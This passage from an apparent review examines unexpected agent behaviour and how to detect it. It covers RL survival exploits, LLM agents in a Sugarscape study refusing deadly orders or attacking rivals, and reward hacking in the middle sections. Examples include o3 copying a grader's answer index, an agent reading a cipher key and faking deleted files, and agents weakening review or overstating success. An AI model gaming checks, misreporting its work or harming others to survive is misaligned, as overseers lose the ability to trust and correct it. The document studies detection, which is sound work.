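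That was a poor choice under the stated objective. The researchers trained for a million steps because the reward had stopped rising by then, so the prey had probably settled on a poor policy that more of the same training would not have improved much. These prey seem to have learned more caution than the reward justified, whereas the delivery agent could fail to learn a ten-step wait that would have increased its reward.

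The evidence that the prey hid is weaker than the evidence that they avoided the predator. The researchers identified hiding by pausing recordings whenever predator and prey met and studying the encounter frame by frame. They do not report how often prey went behind a barrier, or how often prey trained without the predator did so by chance. They acknowledge that their field has no agreed method for interpreting such behaviour, and that one apparent case of cooperation may have been a coincidence. The capture figures also need careful interpretation, because the cautious prey foraged less. They were caught 9.3 times for every 100 good objects, compared with 6.9 times for prey that had never trained with a predator.

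### Safety in a flock

Prey can also use one another for protection. Boids, the standard simulation of flocking, gives each artificial bird three rules: head the same way as its neighbours, stay close to them, and do not crowd them. Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave their prey none of these rules. A prey agent received a reward of 1 for each step it survived and −1,000 when the predator caught and killed it.

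The researchers describe this as a reward for surviving as long as possible. Even without the penalty, capture would have lowered the agent's total reward by ending the survival bonus. An episode lasted up to 10,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999999, the bonus for surviving all of them was worth about 9,950.

The researchers designed the predator so that a crowd could distract it. When several prey were nearby, it picked one at random and followed it for a while, so each prey in a group of five had a one-in-five chance of becoming the target. The predator moved at the same speed as the prey but occasionally leapt forward. One prey agent learned at a time, and after each episode the researchers copied its policy to the others.

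The trained prey formed a swarm within about 40 frames. To test whether they were only fleeing in the same direction, the researchers fixed the predator in one place. The prey still gathered at the point furthest from it and circled each other. This makes it much more likely that the prey had learned to respond to each other as well as to the predator.

But the prey agents lived longer, both individually and as a group, when they all followed a simple programmed rule instead of flocking. The rule was to turn away from the predator and ignore the other prey. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the training method kept the prey from finding this rule because only one agent was learning at a time. If the others stay together, an agent that leaves the group is more likely to become the target, so the learner does better by staying. This is a hypothesis, supported by their observation that the predator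 usually caught prey that had become separated from the swarm.

Agents can also learn to flock without a predator. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025), agents in an unbounded space learned to move as a flock because their training discouraged both crowding and separation. They matched direction with their neighbours and also moved closer to the more distant ones. Someone who saw only the two flocks could not conclude that fear of capture, or even a history of capture, explained either of them.

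### Leaving the fight to someone else

The delivery agent benefits from standing near somebody who can deal with an attacker. Jakob Foerster describes a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Each agent controlled one unit in a small battle, and the researchers were pleased to see the reward rise during training. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they could control their units. The game's built-in program, a fairly strong player, then took over and fought for them.

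The researchers changed the boundary so that the program no longer intervened. The behaviour had worked because the program fought better than the agents did. It was not clearly self-protection, since the units still had to fight, and Foerster does not report how many survived.

Agents can also look timid for reasons unrelated to danger. In a 2021 competition based on NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters there instead of trying to finish the game. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which gave points for kills. The risk of dying further down could also have kept the agents on the early levels, but Dharna and colleagues do not describe a test that would distinguish between the two explanations.

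An agent can sometimes earn more reward by postponing a fight. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) designed an arena where agents can attack each other. In its most competitive version, an agent gets 1 for each step alive, −1 for each step after its death, 100 for a kill and −100 for dying. Fanti points out that, depending on the reward for a kill, an agent may do better to survive as long as possible before attacking. If the others play on for 500 steps after an agent dies, it misses out on 500 points for staying alive and loses another 500 in penalties, on top of the 100 for dying. With only ten steps left, the extra loss is 20. This reasoning considers only the reward, so training might not produce an agent that waits.

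### Fireballs that never formed

In the prey experiments, the danger was real within the simulation, but an agent may also protect itself by exploiting an error in how the danger is modeled. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which can move sideways to dodge them. The score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

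The agent trained in a simulation produced by two neural networks rather than in the game itself. The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolution strategy then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters, favouring versions that survived longest in the simulation.

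In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some of the simulated games. If a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. This trick does not exist in Doom. It worked in the simulation because the prediction network only approximated the game. The controller could also read the network's internal state, much as if a player could see the game's memory, and so could steer the network into situations where its predictions were wrong.

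Raising a setting called the temperature made the predictions more random. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the substitute | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the substitute had learned nothing useful. The score of 2,086 came at the lowest temperature, where the monsters in the substitute never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller therefore had no reason to learn to dodge, and its score does not measure the fireball trick.

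More randomness made the substitute harder to exploit, but at a setting of 1.30 it also became harder for the controller to learn from. The controller trained at that setting averaged lower in the real game than the best one, but its scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556. Ha and Schmidhuber call its strategy less risky. They had not given it a risk-averse objective, so training in a less predictable world was enough to make it take less risk.

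The gap between the two scores is what we would expect if the delivery agent trained in a simulator where attackers freeze near guards. The evidence for the gap is good, since each score in the real game is an average over 100 games. The trick itself is documented with a description and pictures, but there is no count of how often it worked.

### Pausing before a loss and dying to score

Some programs avoid a bad ending by stopping the game. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents an automatic player for Nintendo Entertainment System games. A lexicographic ordering ranks lists of numbers as a dictionary ranks words, by comparing the first entries, then the second if the first match, and so on. Murphy explains in a talk summary that one program infers what "winning" is from a person's play, and a second searches for the button presses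 that win the most.

A blog post about the method, *Level 1 of Super Mario Bros. is easy with lexicographic orderings*, adds that the programs look only at the console's memory and try to increase certain numbers stored there, whatever those numbers mean. This worked well in games where the player runs from left to right, but badly in Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks together. Just before losing, the program paused the game and never resumed it.

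The program found the pause in Tetris by searching for a good sequence of button presses, not by being rewarded for earlier pauses. When every other sequence led to a loss, pausing presumably kept the numbers from falling. The case is therefore evidence about what such an objective favours, but not about what training would reinforce. Unlike waiting beside the guard, pausing Tetris forever earns no further reward, so it is worthwhile only if the objective treats a loss as worse than no change.

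In the arcade-style game Road Runner, agents learned to lose a life to earn more points. The player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found. By dying at a precise moment on the first level, an agent could repeat part of that level, where it earned more points than on the second, which takes a long time to master. The deaths were not accidents, because the coyote is easy to avoid on the first level.

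Suppose that repeating part of the first level is worth 1,000 points, and that an unpractised agent would earn 300 on the second before losing a life there. Dying early then gains it an extra 700 points. A skilled player who could earn 2,000 on the second level would lose 1,000 by dying early. But an agent that keeps returning to the first level gets no practice on the second, so it may never become skilled enough to score more without the exploit. In the version of the guard example where an injured agent starts again, injury is only a delay worth risking, whereas losing a life in Road Runner increases the unpractised agent's score.

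The researchers treated all deaths on the first level as catastrophes and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to prevent them. They warn that an agent exploring at random may find ways to die that don't resemble the Blocker's training examples, and so learn a new version of the exploit.

### A robot that moves towards adults

A robot in an Osaka shopping mall did something that looks very much like standing beside a guard. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes work by Dražen Brščić and colleagues with Robovie 2, which patrolled the mall and politely asked people in its way to step aside. Unsupervised groups of children deliberately blocked its path. Some then hit and kicked it, and one called it an idiot eight times.

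The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse happened, and found that the main risk came from groups of children with no adults nearby. When the robot met somebody, it estimated the probability of abuse from how long the interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were around, and whether the people present were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, the robot moved towards a taller person or a more crowded area, where an adult could intervene. This reduced the abuse in trials in the mall.

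Data from the mall shaped the robot's estimate of risk, but people wrote the rule that sent it towards taller people in response. Its movements are therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning produces self-protection. If adults started hitting the robot, it would keep approaching them until somebody rewrote the rule, while an agent that was still learning from its injuries might come to avoid them.

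IEEE Spectrum also reports interviews with children who had abused the robot. 74% of them described it as human-like and 13% as machine-like, and half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. People who watched the robot hurry towards an adult might likewise think it was frightened, although its developers had programmed the whole response.

### Language models at the edge of a poison zone

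A language-model agent may avoid danger in an environment it was never trained in. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents gather resources on a grid. Each agent spent energy on every step and died when it ran out. It could collect energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules but no instruction to survive.

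In one experiment, researchers told the agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the agent had to cross poison, and the researchers warned it that if it stepped there, "you will die soon". Another version had a safe path. The researchers measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Compliance, poison route | Compliance, safe route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
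| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 50% |

The researchers do not give the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each model and route, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. In a related experiment with the same pattern of percentages, one model shared energy an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials produce these figures if the model shared twice in one trial and never in the other five.

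On that basis, 33% means two trials out of six. GPT-4o mini complied three times on the safe route and twice on the poison route, which is no evidence that the poison deterred it. The totals for all eight models are more convincing. Compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials on the safe route to 31 of 48 on the poison route, and three models that had always complied on the safe route accounted for 12 of the 14 fewer compliant trials. It is reasonable to conclude that the danger changed what some models did, though the individual percentages are very uncertain.

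Models counted as always complying advanced about 14 squares on the safe route (nearly 13 for Claude Sonnet 4) but only about 6.7 on the poison route. They probably walked into the poison and died before reaching the treasure. If so, the agents that refused gave up no treasure by staying alive. Their refusal could have come from a preference for survival or from a judgment that dying on the way would not complete the task. The experiment would separate these explanations better if an agent could reach the treasure and die afterwards.

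Another experiment put two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in five of six trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in one of six. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

GPT-4o attacked less when told the situation was only a game, which Masumori and Ikegami suggest reflects a genuine survival instinct. But the added sentence might also have reduced attacks by suggesting a different kind of story or different rules of good conduct. The other models showed no common pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from half to none. The two Claude models and the other three GPT models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku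 shared its energy in most trials.

The researchers conclude that the models learned ways of surviving from the human writing they were trained on. This is plausible, since people write a great deal about avoiding death, and it would explain why the models were cautious even though the simulation gave no reward. However, developers had then trained all eight models further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. That later training could account for much of the difference between a model that shares its last energy and one that kills its neighbour. The study did not compare any model before and after this later training, so it can't show how much of the caution came from human writing. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently in the same simulation.

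## How unexpected solutions are found in trajectories

Many of the agents described so far looked successful until somebody checked what they were doing. An investigator with a trained agent and its trajectories can start with simple checks and move on to more elaborate ones. These checks can show that an agent is doing something unforeseen, but explaining why takes experiments, because several explanations may fit the same trajectory.

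### Comparing the score with the outcome

To find a fault in the stated score, an investigator needs a second measure that training did not use. For example, with a survival bonus of 0.6 per step, the agent that never leaves the guard gets a higher return than one that delivers parcels. A count of parcels at the door would show that the first agent delivers nothing.

The second measure can be another test of the same skill. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, reports that a training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, jumped 20% over a weekend. That score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger ones. Scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, so the team suspected reward hacking and soon found an exploit. An exploit that worked on every benchmark could have raised all the scores together and attracted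 less suspicion.

Measuring the outcome can also miss a fault in how the agent reached it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log and write down the matching ID numbers. An honest solution takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 model instead found an index meant for the grading program and copied the answers with two commands. The run passed because the answers were correct, and only the record of which files the model had opened revealed the shortcut.

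A parcel count also wouldn't show how much of the guard's time the agent used, and a designer who had thought to measure that time might have included it in the reward.

### Watching runs

Watching runs can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Choosing them at random also gives an idea of how common the behaviour is. If it occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random runs is

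1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, watching 50 gives a 64% chance of seeing it, and reaching 95% takes 149.

Reviewing the runs with extreme scores can reveal an unexpected solution faster than reviewing random runs. The network that found the Q*bert bug scored nearly 1 million points in eight of its 30 test games. A reviewer who watched five games chosen at random would have had about an 18% chance of missing the bug, but would have seen it by watching the highest-scoring game.

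The lowest scores can be just as useful. Suppose the delivery agent starts with the attacker present and waits for him to leave. Its return is highest, at 8.57, when he leaves after one step, and a viewer would see only a brief pause. Its return is lowest when he stays longest, and then a viewer can see that the agent keeps waiting as long as he is there.

*Tmax* (2026) shows why reviewers should also read unsuccessful runs. The researchers trained language-model agents to work in a computer terminal, lightly checked their runs on one benchmark, and found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory, called this cheating in its own notes, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and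 typed in the results by hand. Both runs scored 0, so a reviewer who read only high-scoring runs would have missed them. Comparing scores with outcomes would not have revealed them either, because the scoring was correct.

### Counting where the agent spends its time

People can watch only a small share of an agent's runs, but a program can count what happens in all of them. One way to organise the count is the occupancy measure, which Laidlaw and colleagues define for each state s and action a as

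μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × average of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the agent takes action a in state s at step t, otherwise 0]

A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends taking each action in each state. The average return depends only on the sum of these shares, each multiplied by its reward, so two policies can divide their time very differently and still have the same return.

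In the guard example, this happens when the survival bonus is exactly 10/19, or about 0.526, per step. At that value, an agent that waits for the attacker to leave and then delivers does as well as one that stays beside the guard forever to collect the bonus.

| | Waits out the attacker | Collects the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, attacker present at the start | 10.53 | 10.53 |
| Average return, attacker already gone | 10.53 | 10.53 |
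| Steps spent waiting, attacker present at the start | 4 on average | Every step |
| Steps spent waiting, attacker already gone | 0 | Every step |

The bonus collector gets 20 × 0.526, or 10.53, whether or not the attacker is present. With the attacker gone, the other agent gets 9.03 for its delivery and 1.50 in bonuses on the way. With the attacker present, it gets an average of 7.46 for the later delivery and 3.07 in bonuses, because it is alive for longer. Both agents average 10.53 in each situation, so an investigator who saw only average returns could not tell them apart.

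The two agents differ in how long they wait, but the investigator also has to record whether the attacker is present. Both agents do the same thing while he is there and differ only after he has gone, so a record that stopped after the first step or two would often show no difference.

Average times can also be misleading. Suppose a third agent always waits four steps after seeing an attacker and then sets out. Its average wait is also four steps, but in 32% of episodes it sets out while the attacker is still there. The investigator would need to count how often each agent does this.

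A large environment has too many states to list in a table, so somebody has to group them into categories such as "beside the guard". Behaviour that falls outside these categories will not appear in the count. The count also can't reveal the simulator fault that disables attackers near guards, because the agent might behave the same way in the simulator without that fault.

### Summarising the informative moments

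An investigator who doesn't know which categories to count can have a program pick out important moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed such a method to help people choose between agents and decide when to trust one to work alone. It uses the agent's estimates Q(s, a), the return it expects after taking action a in state s. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the importance of a state as

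I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A state is important if the wrong action there would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. The program runs the agent and keeps a short list of clips, each showing an important state and the moments around it so that viewers can see the context. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one on the list, the program replaces that state's clip with one of the new state.

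For the delivery agent without a survival bonus, waiting with the attacker present is worth 7.46 and setting out is worth 4.62, so the importance of that state is about 2.8. With the attacker gone, waiting one more step lowers the value by only 0.45. Once the agent is on its way, it has only one action, so the importance is zero. A summary with room for one clip would therefore show the moment the investigator needs to see, when the agent waits beside the guard with an attacker nearby.

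But the agent that collects a survival bonus of 0.6 might produce the same clip. It would lose about 6 by setting out while the attacker was present, but only 1.26 by delivering after he had left. The summary would therefore again give priority to the wait with the attacker nearby, and would show the difference only if the clip continued after he left.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes the general form of this problem. Different agents tend to have the same important states, such as those where they must avoid danger, so their summaries can look alike even if one agent is much better overall. The paper proposes summarising the states where two agents disagree. Here, that would be the moment after the attacker leaves, when one agent sets out and the other stays. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, could also help with a single agent. It compares each new state with the most similar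 one already in the summary, so it can keep a less important clip if it shows a different situation.

There has been little research on comparing agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states but only two that compare policies. An earlier survey with the same title (2022) notes that importance measures tend to select extreme behaviour, where a bad action would be much worse than the best one. This is useful when a single mistake can do serious harm, but less so for a fault whose effect builds up slowly, such as collecting a small bonus on every step. The importance scores also depend on the agent's own estimates. If the agent never learned in training that a place was dangerous, it may rate all its actions there about the same, and the summary will leave that place out.

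### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

An investigator may have to repeat these checks whenever the agent becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how faults change with capability. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the arcade game Riverraid. For each, they also defined a true reward, used only to evaluate the agents. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

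More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly as the agent's behaviour changed.

One abrupt change in behaviour produced the blocked on-ramps that Laidlaw and colleagues later saw in the same simulator. The reward was average speed instead of short commutes. Agents with smaller networks let the self-driving cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 22 and the average across all 20 rises to 20.9, although the waiting car never arrives.

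In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the stated reward did not account for the political damage of restricting people before many were visibly ill. Whether the early restrictions were a fault depends on how much weight one gives that damage. Some Riverraid agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start while the game continued. They were rewarded for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, so they could earn reward by staying in place, much like the agent that collects a bonus beside the guard.

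Pan and colleagues also compared the two rewards over 30 runs of the same policy. The rewards usually rose and fell together, even when the policy was exploiting the difference between them. An investigator therefore can't rule out exploitation just because an agent's higher-scoring runs also have better outcomes, because its average outcome may still be worse than a less capable agent's.

The behavior of agents with smaller networks gave little warning of the abrupt changes. In the traffic task, every car joined the highway when these agents were used, so someone who had watched only them could not have predicted from the trend that an agent with a larger network would stop cars from joining.

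### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Because such changes come with little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed Polynomaly, a test for automatic detectors. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. Without seeing the true reward, it has to decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic.

Their own detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. At each pause, they compare the probabilities that the two policies would give to each action in the current state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice among separate actions is

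½ × Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. The distance is 0 if their probabilities are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the only actions are waiting and setting out, and one policy waits 90% of the time and the other 50%, the distance is about 0.11. The detectors then use either the average distance over the run or its range (the largest distance minus the smallest). Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar measure.

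The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, over all such pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies tested | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Joining traffic, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
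| Joining traffic, speed in place of commute | 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and an investigator with a new task would not know which one to use. The samples are also small. The first row covers seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, which a detector in real use would also have to judge.

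A detector of this kind flags any large difference, including an improvement. If the trusted courier always walks straight to the door, an agent that waits for the attacker to leave will differ from it completely at the first step, so the detector would flag the agent even though waiting is the better policy.

Later work still uses distance from a trusted policy, although researchers disagree about how well it works. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to prevent reward hacking during training, in tests that included some of Pan and colleagues' environments. They subtracted a penalty from the stated reward when the new policy's occupancy measure moved away from the trusted policy's. Penalising differences in occupancy gave better true rewards than penalising differences in the choice of actions. They think this is because occupancy also reflects where the actions lead.

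*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, tested whether such a penalty can separate exploits from real improvements. In four small grid worlds, the researchers compared a safe policy, an exploiting policy trained on the stated reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. They gave each policy a total of

stated return − λ × distance from the safe policy

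and looked for a weight λ that would rank the good policy above both the others. Often there was none. To see how this can happen, suppose the stated returns are 5 for the safe policy, 8 for the good one and 12 for the exploiting one. If the good policy is at a distance of 1 and the exploiting one at a distance of 2, λ must be below 3 for the good policy to beat the safe one, but above 4 for it to beat the exploiting one. If the exploiting policy is at a distance of 3, any λ between 2 and 3 works.

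The grid worlds are much simpler than the traffic simulator, so the grid-world results don't overturn the earlier ones. Distance can be a good way to detect exploits when they take the agent much further from its usual behaviour than real improvements do, but that may not be true in a new task.

### When the trajectory is a transcript

The trajectory of a language-model agent is a transcript of its instructions, the commands it ran, the results, and often the reasoning it wrote before acting. People can read these transcripts, but they are long and numerous, so most studies use a program to judge them.

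Three studies from 2026 used different methods to find unexpected solutions in trajectories. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks such as processing data and searching logs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* details the review by Cursor, which also trains its own coding model. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers real working sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff.

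| Study | Transcripts | Judge | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Test runs of 13 models | Fixed rules applied to logs of commands and files | 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs |
| Jain | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | A language-model agent that could not see whether the run had passed | None reported |
| Transluce | 8,600 coding sessions | Claude Opus 5, following detailed written criteria | Spot checks while the criteria were being written |

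Thaman's rules flagged between 0% and 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base but trained mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' later training differed in other ways. The exact rates are uncertain. Thaman reports ten instances of each kind of task, and even if each instance's six steps are counted separately, 60 observations cannot produce the 0.4% he gives for DeepSeek-V3 on one kind.

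Thaman's manual check confirmed 47 of the 50 flagged runs and found no missed exploits among the 50 unflagged ones. The unflagged sample is too small to rule out a substantial number of missed exploits. If 5.8% of all unflagged runs contained one, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average, so missed exploits on that scale would nearly double the rate. Thaman describes his rates as lower bounds.

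False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 sessions in 1,000 contain severe misconduct, and a judge catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That adds about ten false alarms, so roughly a third of the flagged sessions would be innocent. Transluce's researchers tried to reduce such errors by testing their criteria on 100 random sessions, reading cases the judge had marked severe, and comparing the verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. They also used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to generate arguments that each severe case was innocent, and reviewed the disagreements themselves.

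A second automated judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, found that seven of nine alarms from an early rule-based check were false. A language-model judge had made the same mistake, so its agreement with the check looked like confirmation until people read the transcripts.

Transluce's figure of nearly 2% comes from the SWE-chat sessions. Agents severely weakened or avoided review in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severely overstated their success in 1.8% of 4,788. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Differences in the work, the models and the users could all contribute to this gap. Almost half of the severe cases of avoiding review came from one user, so the 1.9% depends heavily on that person's sessions. This may be because the user's instructions included explicit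 review rules that an agent could break.

Cursor's judge found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs used known solutions, which came mainly from two places. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the published fix on the web, and in 9% it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. When Cursor removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

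This second measurement supports the finding that retrieval raised the score and suggests by how much. If 63% of the successes used a known solution, about 55% of all runs succeeded that way. But the score fell by only 14 percentage points under the restrictions, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks itself. The estimate is rough because the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, though its own model's score fell more, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

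Reviewers can also find exploits by reading the models' written reasoning. Among models that reveal their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits. He does not say how many runs this figure covers, or who or what decided whether a run contained a rationale. He describes his printed examples as verbatim in one place and as synthetic reconstructions in another, so they are better treated as illustrations than as evidence.

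In those examples, the written reasoning describes the exploit as an efficient way to finish the task. A search for words such as "cheat" would miss such reasoning, though it would have caught the cipher case in *Tmax*. The other 28% of exploits had no written rationale, so a reviewer would have to find them from the agent's actions. Written reasoning can also stop being informative when developers train against it, because a model may learn to omit the revealing parts and keep the behaviour.

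## How to test why an agent waits beside the guard

Suppose that an investigator has one short recording of the delivery agent. The agent stands beside the guard for two steps with an attacker in view, and then the recording stops. At least five explanations fit:

- The agent uses the guard's protection.
- It has a habit of standing on that spot.
- It goes to anything that looks like a guard.
- It is collecting a survival bonus and will never deliver.
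- It is exploiting a simulator fault that freezes attackers near guards.

To choose between the five explanations, the investigator has to change the room so that they predict different behaviour. More recordings of the same two steps would fit all five equally well.

### What each explanation predicts

Most of these tests would not work on the agent in the original example. Its state contains only two facts, so it could not detect that the guard had moved. Suppose instead that the agent sees a map of the room and can walk to any square. During training, it encountered sleeping guards, who protect nobody, and walls that give shelter. Without that experience, an agent might ignore a wall only because it had not learned that walls give shelter.

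The table gives predictions for a fixed policy, which the investigator runs in the changed room without further training.

| Explanation | Guard stands elsewhere | No attacker | Guard is asleep | No guard, but a wall gives shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the protection | Waits at the guard's new place | Sets out at once | Sets out at once | Waits behind the wall |
| Habit tied to the spot | Waits at the old place | Waits at the old place | Waits at the old place | Waits at the old place |
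| Drawn to the guard's appearance | Waits at the guard's new place | Stays with the guard | Stays with the guard | Ignores the wall |
| Collects a large survival bonus | Waits at the guard's new place | Never delivers | Looks for a safer place | Stays behind the wall, even after the attacker leaves |
| Exploits a simulator fault | Waits at the guard's new place | Sets out at once | Waits, if attackers freeze near sleeping guards too | Waits behind the wall |

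Moving the guard shows whether the agent waits there out of a habit tied to the spot, but it doesn't distinguish between the other four explanations. Removing the attacker then separates an agent that uses the guard for protection from one that stays near guards for their own sake or to collect a bonus. In each room, the investigator can record where the agent spends its time over many runs, since a single run may be a fluke.

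The simulator fault is the hardest to detect this way, because the guard does keep the agent safe inside the faulty simulator, and the agent responds to protection whether or not a fault produces it. The investigator therefore has to test the simulator, for example by programming a dummy to stand beside a guard in a real building and counting how often attackers reach it.

The prediction for a sleeping guard also depends on how dangerous it is to stand beside him. If the risk is 20% per step, the same as in the open, waiting returns 3.99 on average and setting out at once returns 4.62, so a risk-neutral agent should leave. If he is only drowsy and the risk is 10%, waiting returns 5.38 and the agent should stay. The better choice changes at a risk of about 15%. Staying with a drowsy guard is therefore not evidence that the agent is attached to guards, and the investigator needs to do this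 calculation before interpreting the result.

### A fighter that stands still

A fighting game provides a small real example of a control. A developer who posts on Reddit as DIAMBRA_AIArena described an agent that learned to pace back and forth until the clock ran out. The pacing tricked the game's scripted opponent and led to a higher total reward in the long run. According to the developer, no specific reward encouraged it.

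Another user asked what would happen if the character just stood in place. The developer's team already had a program that does nothing, which it used for software tests, and the answer was that the opponent chases this character and kills it. Standing still is therefore not enough to run out the clock, so something about the agent's movement matters.

The control doesn't show whether that something is the distance, the rhythm or the direction. The developer also doesn't say how many fights there were, so this is weak evidence by itself. But the test was easy to run, and it eliminated the simplest rival explanation. For the delivery agent, a similar control would be a dummy that stands on the same square with no guard nearby.

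### Testing a policy or retraining it

An investigator can also change the room or the reward and train the agent again. This shows what the objective favours under the new conditions. To learn what the existing policy responds to, the investigator would run it without retraining.

The difference matters when a reward has shaped the behaviour but can't be detected from it. At a discount factor of 0.8, a risk-neutral agent sets out at once. If it also receives a bonus of 0.1 for each step it survives, waiting for the attacker to leave is worth 3.57 and setting out at once is worth 3.44, so the agent waits. Once the attacker has gone, delivering is worth 6.64 and staying forever only 0.50, so it leaves promptly. In every column of the table, this agent would behave like one that uses the guard's protection. Yet if the designers removed the bonus and retrained it, it could learn to set out at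 once.

Retraining can also mislead. Suppose the investigator removes the attacker, trains the agent again and finds that it no longer waits. This doesn't prove that it used to wait because of the attacker. With no attacker, each step of waiting reduces the value of the delivery by 5%, so further training would also tend to remove a habit. The investigator needed to run the old policy in the empty room before retraining it.

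### CoinRun

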